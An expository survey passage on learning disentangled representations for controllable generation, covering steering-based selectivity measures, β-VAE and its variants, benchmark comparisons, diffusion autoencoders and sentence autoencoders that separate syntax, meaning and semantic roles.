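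Mueller and colleagues measure this by steering the feature most correlated with each factor value. A probe on the network's final layer then estimates how every factor value has changed. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence) after steering the feature for value $i$. They define

$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\ne i}|\Delta_{ij}|},\qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\ne i}|\Delta_{ji}|}$$

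The sums exclude other values of the same factor, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Selectivity concerns the effects of one feature, whereas independence compares how a factor's own feature and other features affect that factor.

Suppose steering has the following effects, with one number per factor for simplicity:

| Steered feature | Tense | Sentiment | Domain |
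|---|---|---|---|
| tense | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| sentiment | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| domain | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The tense feature has a selectivity of $3.0/(1.5+0.5)=1.5$. Tense has an independence of $3.0/(0.2+0.1)=10$ because steering the other features barely changes it. The sentiment feature has a selectivity of 4, but sentiment has an independence of only 0.5 because steering the tense or domain feature also changes sentiment.

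The scores have no upper limit because neither denominator includes the target's own effect. Including it would lower the tense feature's score from 1.5 to 0.6. A score of 1 means the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. At the lower end, the four factors of Mueller and colleagues have eleven values in all, and a feature that moved all of them equally would score between 1/9 and 1/7, depending on its factor. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A feature that moves tense by 0.03 and sentiment and domain by 0.01 each would still score 1.5.

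Disjointness concerns pairs of features. Two features are disjoint when steering both at once has the same effect as adding their separate effects:

$$\Delta_i(f_i,f_j)=\Delta_i(f_i)+\Delta_i(f_j)$$

Mueller and colleagues test this by comparing the predicted sum with the measured change at several steering strengths. Suppose steering the tense and domain features together changes tense by 3.1, sentiment by 4.0 and domain by 2.5. These changes equal the sums of the two rows in the table, so the features are disjoint. This makes their side effects predictable, but not necessarily small. The two features raise sentiment by 1.5 and 2.5, so someone who wanted to change only tense and domain would also get a much more positive sentence. Conversely, two features that each leave sentiment alone are not disjoint if they change it in combination.

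None of these measures detects unlabelled factors, so a feature that encodes tense and formality equally has a disentanglement of 1 if formality has no labels. If steering the tense feature above also changed voice by 1.0, including voice in the test would lower the feature's selectivity from 1.5 to 1.0. Adding factors to the test can lower the score but never raise it, so selectivity measured on four factors is an upper bound on the selectivity of the same steering when those four and others are tested.

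## Image autoencoders trained to separate factors

The best-known methods for separating image factors without labels change one term in the training objective of a variational autoencoder. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the penalty by a constant β, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term still rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second still penalises codes that move away from the prior. With $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary variational autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues derived the objective from the problem of reconstructing as well as possible while keeping the divergence below some limit. The multiplier $\beta$ enforces that limit. The derivation does not give a value for $\beta$, because the best value depends on the dataset and the network.

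### What a larger β does

A small calculation shows the main effects. Suppose a factor follows a standard bell curve and one latent variable encodes it with some noise. Let $r$ be the share of the factor's variance that the decoder can't recover, and let the reconstruction error be $wr$, so that $w$ is large for factors that affect many pixels. The cheapest code with that precision has a divergence of $-\tfrac12\ln r$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training then minimises

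$$wr-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ln r$$

and the best choice is $r=\beta/2w$. If that comes to 1 or more, the latent variable carries no information about the factor. For three factors with different weights, the unrecovered shares are:

| Factor | $w$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horizontal position | 50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| size | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| orientation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

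A larger β therefore makes the code represent every factor less precisely, and the factors with little effect on the pixels disappear first. Higgins and colleagues saw both effects in trained models, which produced blurrier reconstructions and lost some factors. Their disentanglement score rose with β and then fell, which they attribute to the code having too little capacity for all the factors and so compressing several of them together.

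The same calculation shows how β can strengthen the preference for the right axes that comes from adding independent noise to each latent variable. With $\beta=4$, if position and size from the table each have their own latent variable, the total reconstruction error is 4 and the code takes 2.07 nats. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the error at 4 but raises the code length to 2.62 nats, because both latent variables now have to be fairly precise. The gap of 0.55 nats is the same for any β that leaves both factors in the code, and the objective multiplies it by β. But when two factors have equal weights, as horizontal and vertical position roughly do, the gap is zero and this preference disappears.

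This explanation is simplified from one by Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. They tested part of it on dSprites, a dataset of small white shapes on a black background. They gave a network the true factors, let it learn how much noise to add to each, and trained it to draw the images while they raised the information its code could carry from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the code held only position. The code began to include size at about 6 nats, and the drawings showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. The experiment shows the order in which factors become worth encoding, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder would find them, because the network was given the true factors.

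Burgess and colleagues then trained an autoencoder in the same way. They replaced the penalty with $\gamma\,|D_{KL}-C|$, where $\gamma=1000$, and raised the target $C$ from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps so that factors could enter the code one after another. On a coloured version of dSprites, they report sharp reconstructions. Judging by eye, they also report separate latent variables for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and three for colour.

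### Images with every combination of factors

Higgins and colleagues made the dSprites dataset for research on separating factors. A program drew every combination of 3 shapes (square, oval and heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, which gives $3\times6\times40\times32\times32=737{,}280$ images of 64 by 64 pixels. Shapes3D has 480,000 images of a coloured object in a simple room, covering every combination of 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 viewing angles and 10 colours each for the floor, the wall and the object. Cars3D contains renderings of car models that vary in the type of car and the horizontal and vertical viewing angles.

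Drawing every combination of factor values makes the factors independent, because every size, for example, occurs equally often at every position. It also leaves no hidden factor that changes along with a labelled one. Higgins and colleagues spaced each factor's values closely, so that neighbouring values give similar images. In preliminary tests, finer spacing seemed to help their method, so some of its success may depend on how finely each factor is sampled.

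### One latent traversal

A latent traversal tests a code by changing one number in it. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with ten latent variables and $\beta=4$ on dSprites, and examined it as follows:

1. The encoder turns an image, say of a heart, into ten means.
2. The experimenter replaces one of them by −3 and then by a series of values up to 3, which covers three standard deviations of the prior on each side. The other nine keep their values.
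3. The decoder draws an image from each altered code, and the experimenter looks for what changed.

In this model, one latent variable moved the shape horizontally, one moved it vertically and one changed its size. Two more changed its rotation and seemed to follow the cosine and sine of the angle. Higgins and colleagues don't name a latent variable that changed the type of shape. In a model trained with $\beta=1$, all but one of the latent variables they describe encoded at least two factors.

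Changing one number at a time can fail for rotation, which is encoded by a pair of numbers. If the two numbers were exactly the cosine and sine of the angle, turning a heart from 0 to 90 degrees would change them from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Changing only the first number to 0 would give (0, 0), which does not correspond to any angle. Rotation is still easy to control, but only for someone who knows that the two numbers belong together.

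Small changes to a latent variable can also have large effects. Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a single blurred dot that varied only in its two coordinates. The model with $\beta=150$ used two latent variables, and changing either one moved the dot smoothly. The ordinary autoencoder spread the coordinates over four latent variables. Changing these usually moved the dot smoothly too, but at some points a tiny change made the dot jump or produced two dots.

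A traversal intervenes on the code, so it is directly relevant to control. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, regard traversals as useful for spotting failures but poor for comparing methods. A fair comparison would require someone to judge traversals from many images and training runs by eye.

Early disentanglement scores could be high even when a model had failed to encode one of the factors. Higgins and colleagues reported 99.2% for their β-VAE on dSprites, against 61.6% for an ordinary autoencoder, on a test in which a linear classifier has to identify the factor that two batches of images share. Kim and Mnih then found a β-VAE that scored 100% on this test, with shape left out, although it encoded only horizontal position, vertical position and size, not rotation. The classifier could identify a shared rotation by elimination when none of the other three factors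 was fixed, so the 99.2% is weaker evidence of separation than it seems.

### Which part of the penalty separates factors

The trade-off between separation and sharpness led two groups to take the penalty apart. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, which is the average of $q(z|x)$ over all images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the average penalty is a sum of three terms:

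$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\|p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)+\sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big)$$

The first term is the mutual information between image and code, or how much information the code carries about which image produced it. The second is the total correlation, which measures how far the latent variables are from being independent. The total correlation is 1 bit for the code $(t+s,\ t-s)$ of tense and sentiment, and zero for $(t,s)$. The third term compares the distribution of each individual latent variable with its prior.

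β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. Penalising total correlation favours independent latent variables, but penalising mutual information removes detail that the decoder needs. Both groups therefore kept the ordinary penalty and raised only the weight of total correlation. Chen and colleagues called their version β-TCVAE:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)]-I(x;z)-\beta\,\mathrm{TC}(z)-\sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big)$$

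Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE subtracts an extra $\gamma\,\mathrm{TC}(z)$ from the ordinary VAE objective. *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) notes that the two objectives are the same when $\gamma=\beta-1$.

They differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is expensive to compute exactly because $q(z)$ depends on every image in the dataset. FactorVAE trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. To make a shuffled code, it takes each latent variable's value from a different image in the batch, which preserves the distribution of each variable and destroys any dependence between them. If the discriminator gives a code the probability $D(z)$ of being real, the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over real codes approximates the total correlation. β-TCVAE needs no second network. For a batch of $M$ images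 from a dataset of $N$, it uses

$$\log q(z_i)\approx\log\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}q(z_i|x_j)$$

which is too low on average. Kim and Mnih's discriminator also underestimated total correlation throughout, but the true value still fell during training, and fell further for larger γ.

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with β-VAE using a new score that avoids the fault described above. To compute it, they fixed one factor, found the latent variable that varied least, and checked how often that variable identified the factor. On dSprites, the best setting of FactorVAE averaged about 0.82, against 0.73 for the best β-VAE, at nearly the same reconstruction error. On Shapes3D, the top average scores were similar, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). Both methods often failed to separate shape from size on Shapes3D, and neither captured shape reliably on dSprites.

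Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE separated factors better than β-VAE when both fit the data equally well. Dropping the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which suggests that the weight on total correlation matters most. But the ranking of methods depended on the network. With fully connected layers, FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites, although FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have equivalent objectives. Even β-TCVAE did poorly in many runs.

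Low total correlation does not guarantee separation, as the code $(t,\ ts)$ shows. Kim and Mnih give a simpler example, in which only one latent variable carries information. The variables are then independent, but the informative one can't hold several factors separately.

### The 2019 comparison

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues compared six of these methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the method with a rising information target. They trained each method with six penalty strengths on seven datasets, using 50 random seeds per setting, which multiplies out to 12,600 models. The datasets were dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D, SmallNORB (images of toys), and three versions of dSprites with random colours, noise or patches of a painting in the background. All models used the same network architecture and ten latent variables.

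Penalty strength and random seed together mattered more than the choice of method. With a lucky seed, a run with a bad penalty strength often beat a less lucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values. Testing those values would be more likely to change the ranking of methods than to remove the effect of the seed.

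They then looked for a way to pick good models without labels. Neither the reconstruction error, the penalty, nor the estimated total correlation consistently predicted the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing a setting on a labelled dataset and using it on another. With the same dataset and score but a different seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% with a different dataset, and to 54.9% with a different dataset and a different score. Because ties counted as successes, the last figure is hardly better than chance.

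They also found a problem with using the encoder's means as the representation. The methods train noisy samples of the code to be independent, but researchers usually take the means and ignore the noise. For most of the methods, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means. This can happen when a latent variable is nearly all noise. Suppose the first variable encodes size almost exactly, and the second has a mean one tenth as large as the first's, plus noise with a spread close to 1. The correlation is 1 between the means but only about 0.1 between the samples, so the dependence adds little to a penalty on the samples.

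In this comparison, Locatello and colleagues also tested a common argument for disentanglement, that a later task should need fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the code, and divided accuracy after 100 training examples by accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with a higher ratio. This is limited evidence against the argument, because few of the models separated the factors well and the study used only one kind of task. The study did not measure control, so the result has little bearing on it.

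### Combinations missing from the data

People often want to control a feature to produce something the data lack. Higgins and colleagues expected a code that separates factors to help, because knowledge about one factor could carry over to new combinations of the others. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) had already claimed that disentangled representations allow such inference without examples of the new combination.

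A separated code does not by itself guarantee that a network will handle new combinations of factors correctly. Suppose a code stores exactly size and brightness, and the training images include no shapes that are both large and bright. Two decoders could draw all the other shapes identically, and so have the same training score, but draw completely different things for the code "large and bright". The result depends on how each decoder extrapolates. The encoder must also extrapolate when it receives an image of a new combination.

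The early evidence that models extrapolate well consists of selected pictures. A β-VAE trained on images of chairs generated an armchair with the round base of an office chair, a combination that was not in the dataset. Chen and colleagues varied single latent variables of a face model up to six standard deviations from the mean, and say that it can generate rare faces such as bald women. These examples show that new combinations are possible, but not how often the attempt fails or whether other features of the face changed too.

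Rendered data allow a stricter test, because the experimenter can choose which combinations of factors to remove. Removing every heart from the right half of dSprites would take out 122,880 images, a sixth of the total, and the model would then have to draw a heart there. Holding out images at random is a much easier test, since nearly every missing heart would still have a match in the training set one position to the left or right. A high disentanglement score from a model trained on the full grid is therefore no evidence that it can fill in a whole region missing from its training data.

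Correlated factors cause a milder version of the same difficulty. Penalising total correlation is then questionable, because the correct code has some. If size and brightness are jointly Gaussian with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, their total correlation is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.6^2)\approx0.22$ nats. Their sum and difference are independent, so a code that stores those instead has zero total correlation, and a heavier penalty favours it more strongly.

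Chen and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could separate the two angles of a rendered head when nothing else in the images varied. They sampled the angles in four ways: uniformly and independently, unevenly but independently, dependently without correlation, and with correlation. The most common pose was at most four times as likely as the rarest. Under every scheme, some runs separated the angles, but fewer did so when the sampling was uneven. β-TCVAE did better than β-VAE under all four schemes. The preference for aligned noise may sometimes outweigh the pressure towards a mixed code, but the experiment does not test that explanation. It also does not test combinations of angles excluded from training, because every pose had some chance of being sampled.

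### Diffusion models

More recent work replaces the decoder with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. This gives sharper pictures than the older decoders and offers another way to limit the information in the code. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) describes finding the best β as practically impossible and a hand-set schedule for increasing information capacity as hard to control. It combines a β-VAE with a diffusion model so that capacity can grow automatically.

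EncDiff is a diffusion autoencoder trained without a penalty for disentanglement. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and several small networks in parallel turn those numbers into separate vectors called tokens. The denoising network receives the tokens through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image depend more on some tokens than on others. When the corrupted image is almost all noise, the tokens are nearly the denoiser's only source of information about the original.

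The random seed still matters in these models. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (July 2026), Rasal, Kori and colleagues trained a small diffusion autoencoder on Shapes3D with 25 seeds and tracked reconstruction and disentanglement throughout. The runs fell into two groups, one in which reconstruction improved quickly while disentanglement lagged, and another in which both improved gradually. By the end, reconstruction was about equally good in both groups, but the second had clearly better disentanglement. The groups had already split after about 576,000 of the 3 million training images.

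Rasal and colleagues suspected two causes, one of which was the denoiser's skip connections. These carry fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones, so the denoiser can do without the tokens. Removing the connections improved disentanglement but made reconstruction much worse. Their method, SteeringDRL, instead gives each connection a learned gate that starts almost closed.

The other suspected cause was the amount of noise in early training. The denoiser's input is $\alpha x_0+\sigma\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is a compressed version of the image, $\epsilon$ is noise and $\alpha^2+\sigma^2=1$. The log signal-to-noise ratio is $\lambda=\ln(\alpha^2/\sigma^2)$. At $\lambda=-5$ the input is almost all noise ($\alpha^2\approx0.007$), and at $\lambda=12$ the noise is negligible. SteeringDRL starts with $\lambda$ between 0 and 10 and widens the range to between −5 and 12 over the first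 32,000 steps. The role of noise is still unclear. Training the small model only on heavy noise gave fairly good early disentanglement, but in the larger model a schedule that began with heavy noise led to the group that prioritized reconstruction.

Rasal and colleagues compared SteeringDRL with an EncDiff baseline of the same capacity, trained on the same number of images. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten seeds. The "least-variance score" is Kim and Mnih's measure, and $D$ is the disentanglement score based on how much each feature contributes to predicting each factor. MPI3D-toy is a rendered dataset of a robot arm.

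| Dataset | Tokens | Least-variance score, EncDiff | Least-variance score, SteeringDRL | $D$, EncDiff | $D$, SteeringDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 10 | 0.921 ± 0.093 | 0.991 ± 0.017 | 0.828 ± 0.099 | 0.926 ± 0.043 |
| Shapes3D | 20 | 0.995 ± 0.010 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.916 ± 0.041 | 0.954 ± 0.030 |
| Cars3D | 10 | 0.714 ± 0.035 | 0.987 ± 0.031 | 0.208 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.112 |
| Cars3D | 20 | 0.765 ± 0.037 | 1.000 ± 0.001 | 0.258 ± 0.024 | 0.624 ± 0.071 |
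| MPI3D-toy | 10 | 0.805 ± 0.061 | 0.800 ± 0.043 | 0.627 ± 0.050 | 0.602 ± 0.039 |
| MPI3D-toy | 20 | 0.899 ± 0.024 | 0.870 ± 0.021 | 0.670 ± 0.034 | 0.690 ± 0.031 |

The gains are large on Cars3D, but $D$ stays well below 1 there and varies more between seeds than it did for EncDiff. There is no clear gain on MPI3D-toy. On Shapes3D, much of the improvement in the average comes from changing how the loss weights different noise levels, rather than from the gates or the noise schedule. When Rasal and colleagues made only that change, EncDiff with ten tokens reached a $D$ of 0.932 ± 0.077. The full method had about the same average and a smaller spread, which is still useful to someone who can do only one run and has no labels to check it with.

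A model can also score high on these two measures even if it spreads a factor across several numbers. With ten tokens on Shapes3D, SteeringDRL's mutual information gap was only 0.353, compared with 0.218 for EncDiff, so changing a factor such as wall colour may require changing several numbers together.

The same approach helped a model that assigns a vector to each object in a scene. On ClevrTex, a rendered dataset of textured objects, the average overlap between predicted and true object outlines rose from 55.9% to 68.3% across five seeds. Separating objects this way could help someone replace one object and keep the rest. It does not separate an object's colour from its size, because a single vector describes the whole object.

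Rasal and colleagues' most direct evidence about control is a set of edited images. They replaced the numbers for one attribute in a source image's code with those from a target image. On Shapes3D, the edits with SteeringDRL were more consistent than those with EncDiff, which often confused floor colour, wall colour and object shape. On Cars3D, SteeringDRL isolated the type of car better than EncDiff, which spread it over several numbers. The researchers chose by hand which numbers to swap, and they show example pictures without measuring how much each edit changed the other factors.

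## Sentence autoencoders with separate variables for parts of meaning

A sentence autoencoder has the same parts as an image autoencoder, but its decoder writes one word at a time, using the words already written to help predict the next. The decoder can therefore predict words well with little information from the code, in which case editing the code has little effect on the sentence.

### From a sentence to a vector and back

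Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, adapted the variational autoencoder to sentences. Their model works in four steps:

1. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the words in order and updates a running list of numbers that ends up summarising the sentence.
2. The encoder turns this summary into a noisy code, as in the image models.
3. The decoder, another recurrent network, starts from the code and gives every possible first word a probability.
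4. It predicts each later word from its current state and the word before. During training that word comes from the original sentence, and during generation it is the one the decoder has just chosen.

Without the noise, the points between two codes may not correspond to any sentence. Bowman and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder to decode points between a sentence about buying groceries and one about horses. One result was "horses are to buy any groceries". Noise forces the decoder to produce plausible sentences from a whole region around each code, and their variational model could produce coherent sentences from the points between two codes.

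The noise also makes it easy for the decoder to ignore the code. After "I went to the", the next word is probably a place, whatever the code contains. Early in training the code is unreliable, so the decoder first learns to use the preceding words. The encoder then gets almost no signal about what to encode, while the variational penalty still applies to any information it puts in the code. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to give every sentence the same distribution of codes. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and it happened in almost all of the straightforward training runs by Bowman and colleagues.

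To remedy this, they set the weight of the penalty to 0 at the start of training and gradually raised it to 1, so that the code could start storing information before the full penalty applied. They also hid some of the preceding words from the decoder, which made the code more useful for predicting the next word.

Even so, the average penalty on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, was only 2 nats per sentence. The penalty is an upper limit on the average information in the code, so the code held at most about 3 bits, enough for three yes-or-no properties. The total loss was 101, against 100 for a similar decoder without a code. When all the preceding words were hidden from the decoder, the penalty rose to 15 nats (about 22 bits). The total loss was then 125, against 135 for the same kind of decoder without a code. The fuller code therefore came with much worse overall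 predictions than the 101 achieved when the preceding words were visible.

Later designs build both halves from pretrained language models. Optimus (2020) uses BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. Yingji Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, describes how the code enters GPT-2's attention. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far, then averages those positions' values, with more weight on closer matches. Optimus adds one more key and value, both computed from the code $z$:

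$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[z;K]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[z;V]$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the dimension of each query vector. The code can now influence every word at every layer, but the decoder can still ignore it by giving it an attention weight near zero.

### Image methods on synthetic text

In *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* (2021), Lan Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi tested whether the methods developed for images could separate factors in text without labels. The test required text with known factors, so they made two synthetic datasets.

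In the first dataset, YNOC, each sentence describes a person's job. Its factors are the year (10 values), name (40), occupation (20) and city (30). Three templates put the factors in different orders, for example "in Y, N was a/an O in C". This gives 720,000 sentences.

The second dataset, POS, has a grammar but no intended meaning. Each part of speech is a factor with up to five words, such as "dogs", "cats", "foxes", "horses" and "tigers" for nouns. Every clause has a noun, a verb and another noun, and can also have adjectives, an adverb and a preposition. The dataset has about 2.9 million sentences, with 16 simple structures and 279 that join two clauses. It is harder than YNOC because some factors are missing from some sentences and the noun factor has at least two values in every sentence.

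They scored the codes with six measures. To check the measures themselves, they built perfect codes for a toy dataset with four factors of 20 values each, first with one number per factor and then with two. The scores are percentages:

| Measure | One number per factor | Two numbers per factor |
|---|---|---|
| classifier for the factor two groups share | 100 | 100 |
| modularity | 100 | 100 |
| least-variance score | 100 | 100 |
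| mutual information gap | 81.05 | 5.73 |
| importance-based scores | 66.47 | 63.45 |
| accuracy gap between the two best latent variables | 4.68 | 3.98 |

A perfect code scores less than 5% on the last measure, so a low score on it isn't evidence of poor separation. The formula for the mutual information gap gives 100% in the first case, and the 19-point shortfall probably comes from how the score is estimated.

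The models were recurrent autoencoders with four latent variables for YNOC and eight for POS. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty weight β below 1 to prevent collapse, whereas values above 1 often helped separation in the image methods. They also tried a fixed target $C$ for the penalty and a "sparse" variant, whose prior favours codes with most numbers near zero. The table shows averages over five runs. A latent variable counts as active if its mean varies noticeably between sentences.

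| Model | YNOC penalty | YNOC loss | YNOC active (of 4) | POS penalty | POS loss | POS active (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary autoencoder | – | 8.87 | 4.0 | – | 4.91 | 8.0 |
| variational, β = 1 | 0.02 | 13.48 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 19.57 | 0.2 |
| β = 0.8 | 1.39 | 12.14 | 1.0 | 5.61 | 14.26 | 1.8 |
| β = 0.4 | 3.44 | 10.32 | 1.2 | 7.75 | 13.87 | 2.6 |
| β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 9.72 | 1.0 | 11.19 | 12.03 | 2.8 |
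| target C = 5 | 5.00 | 9.51 | 1.8 | 5.04 | 15.01 | 2.2 |
| target C = 10 | 10.00 | 9.48 | 3.4 | 10.01 | 12.76 | 4.0 |
| sparse, β = 0.1 | 6.11 | 9.49 | 1.0 | 22.14 | 8.47 | 3.0 |
| sparse, β = 0.01 | 15.38 | 7.12 | 3.2 | 45.48 | 3.47 | 8.0 |

On YNOC, a decoder that has learned the templates perfectly but has no code must spread its probability over 720,000 sentences, which gives a loss of $\ln 720{,}000\approx13.49$ nats. The collapsed model's loss was 13.48, so it had learned the whole distribution but nothing about individual sentences. The best model's loss of 7.12 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,200 for the right sentence, so even this model was far from reconstructing its input. The experiment therefore tests separation in codes that had lost much of the information in the sentence.

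No model was clearly best on the six measures. The models' average scores differed little compared with the variation between runs, and the measures often gave conflicting results, as they had for images. The sparse model with β = 0.01 was most often among the top scorers on YNOC, but it did worse than an ordinary autoencoder on POS.

Feeding the code into the decoder at every word, rather than only at the start, raised the number of active latent variables from 1.2 to 2.0 on YNOC and from 2.2 to 4.0 on POS, and improved the disentanglement scores. Hiding the preceding words as well did not help further, contrary to what the researchers expected.

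Zhang and colleagues also trained four of the models on real text and used the models' codes to classify the text by topic. The sparse model was the most accurate on both DBpedia and Yahoo questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separated codes may be easier to classify, though sparsity alone could explain the result.

The test closest to control used the toy dataset, where each "sentence" has four letters with numbers, such as A9 B17 C13 D3. Zhang and colleagues changed one latent variable at a time and decoded the results. In the perfect code, each latent variable changed one letter's number. In both the model that scored best on the shared-factor classifier and the one with the best mutual information gap, only the first latent variable had any effect. It changed A in the former and both A and B in the latter, so neither model could be used to change C or D.

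This is the gap they report between images and text. Their networks were very small, so larger ones might encode more, but a larger network would not remove the basic ambiguity of unlabelled data. The designs below all give training extra information or restrict the architecture.

### Swapping codes between paraphrases

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, gave each sentence two codes of 50 numbers, $y$ for meaning and $z$ for syntax. They trained the model on half a million pairs of paraphrases, on the assumption that only syntax varies within a pair. For paraphrases $x_1$ and $x_2$, the model must reconstruct each sentence from its own syntax code and the other's meaning code:

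$$-\log p(x_1\mid y_2,z_1)-\log p(x_2\mid y_1,z_2)$$

Any information in $y_1$ that is specific to the form of $x_1$ would not help reconstruct $x_2$. Two further losses help separate meaning from syntax. One pulls the meaning codes of paraphrases closer together than those of other sentences, and the other trains the syntax code to predict each word's position.

To test the codes, Chen and colleagues measured how well the similarity of two sentences' codes matched human judgements of their similarity in meaning. They also parsed each sentence by copying the parse tree of the sentence with the nearest code. The "base" model lacks the extra losses, and the "full" model has all three losses and recurrent networks.

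| Test | Meaning code, base | Syntax code, base | Meaning code, full | Syntax code, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar meaning (correlation, %) | 45.5 | 40.8 | 72.9 | 11.3 |
| parsing ($F_1$, %) | 25.2 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 38.8 |

The two codes start out almost interchangeable and become specialised, but their separation is incomplete. The meaning code still scores higher on parsing than a randomly chosen sentence, which scores 19.2, and the syntax code still reflects some meaning. The syntax code also leaves out a lot of syntax, since the best available neighbour would score 71.1.

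Paraphrases often differ in word choice as well. "You're gonna save her life" and "you will save her" are neighbours in the meaning code, but they differ in grammar and formality. To reconstruct the first from the second's meaning code, the syntax code has to supply the informality, so changing the syntax code could also change the tone. Chen and colleagues did not test this because they wanted to measure similarity, not control generation.

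### Attention that separates syntactic roles

Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, tried to obtain the separation through the architecture, without paraphrases or labels. His first model, ADVAE, encodes a sentence as a set of vectors. The encoder and decoder both use attention, so each vector can collect information from different words, and each word the decoder writes can draw on different vectors. Felhi found that these vectors came to hold the main syntactic roles, such as subject, verb and object, and that changing a vector could change what filled the corresponding role. His tests included giving one vector a new random value and swapping a vector between two sentences.

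This is consistent with the result that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the factors, because attention builds in an assumption about how sentences divide into parts. Felhi tested ADVAE on regularly structured sentences and on Yelp reviews.

His second model, QKVAE, uses one set of latent variables to form the keys of the decoder's attention and another to form the values. The values supply pieces of content, while the keys determine which piece the decoder uses at each point. Keeping the values and replacing the keys can turn an active sentence into a passive one. The keys can also remove a piece of content, so they control more than word order. QKVAE transferred syntax or meaning between sentences about as well as an earlier supervised model trained on 50,000 annotated examples.

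A syntactic role corresponds only roughly to a part of meaning. The dragon is the subject of "the dragon damaged the land", but the land is the subject of "the land was damaged by the dragon", which describes the same event. A latent variable for the subject would have to change between these two sentences, while one for the attacker could stay the same.

### Regions for roles and their content

Yingji Zhang, Danilo Carvalho and André Freitas organised codes by semantic role, meaning who does what to whom. In "animals require oxygen for survival", "animals" is the agent, "require" the predicate and "oxygen" the object. Each combination of a role with its content, such as agent-animals, is a feature. They trained the base model, Optimus, on short explanations from elementary science, using role labels from an automatic parser.

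Zhang proposes that each of these features, which have no latent variables of their own, occupies a convex cone in the code space. A convex cone contains every sum $\alpha a+\beta b$ of two of its members $a$ and $b$ with positive weights. A sentence's code then lies where the cones of all its features overlap, and adding the codes of two sentences should preserve any feature they share.

Zhang's published examples only partly support this. Adding "animals require food for survival" to "animals require warmth for survival" gave four sentences, all about animals. But three, including "animals produce milk", lost the predicate "require", which the inputs also shared. In the larger test, some combinations kept the shared feature in fewer than half of the sums. Zhang suggests that the small number of examples for each combination may have affected this result.

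To make an edit, Zhang trains a decision tree to distinguish codes in the source region from codes in the target region. The tree gives a series of thresholds, each on a single latent variable. The method changes the sentence's code to cross these thresholds one by one, keeping earlier changes and decoding after each step.

One published edit is meant to replace "causes" with "means" in "fire causes chemical change". After the second step the sentence is about chemical reactions, and after the third it is about harm to plants. The fourth step replaces fire with smoke. After the eighth, the decoder produces "fire means chemical change", which changes the predicate and keeps the original agent and object. But the next step in the published sequence gives "waste means igneous metal". Because the steps also change other roles, someone has to recognize the clean edit and stop there.

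Another edit is meant to change "water" to "something" in "water is a kind of substance". The path instead passes through "water has a positive impact on a process" and ends at "absorbing something is a kind of process". The edit introduces the target word, but it also adds an action and replaces "substance" with "process". Zhang counts the preserved phrase "is a kind of" in its favour, which is a much weaker standard than requiring that only one role change.

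Zhang also started from 100 sentences with the predicate "cause", and 71% of the edited sentences had the predicate "mean". This measure checks only the predicate, so an edit that produced "waste means igneous metal" would count as a success.

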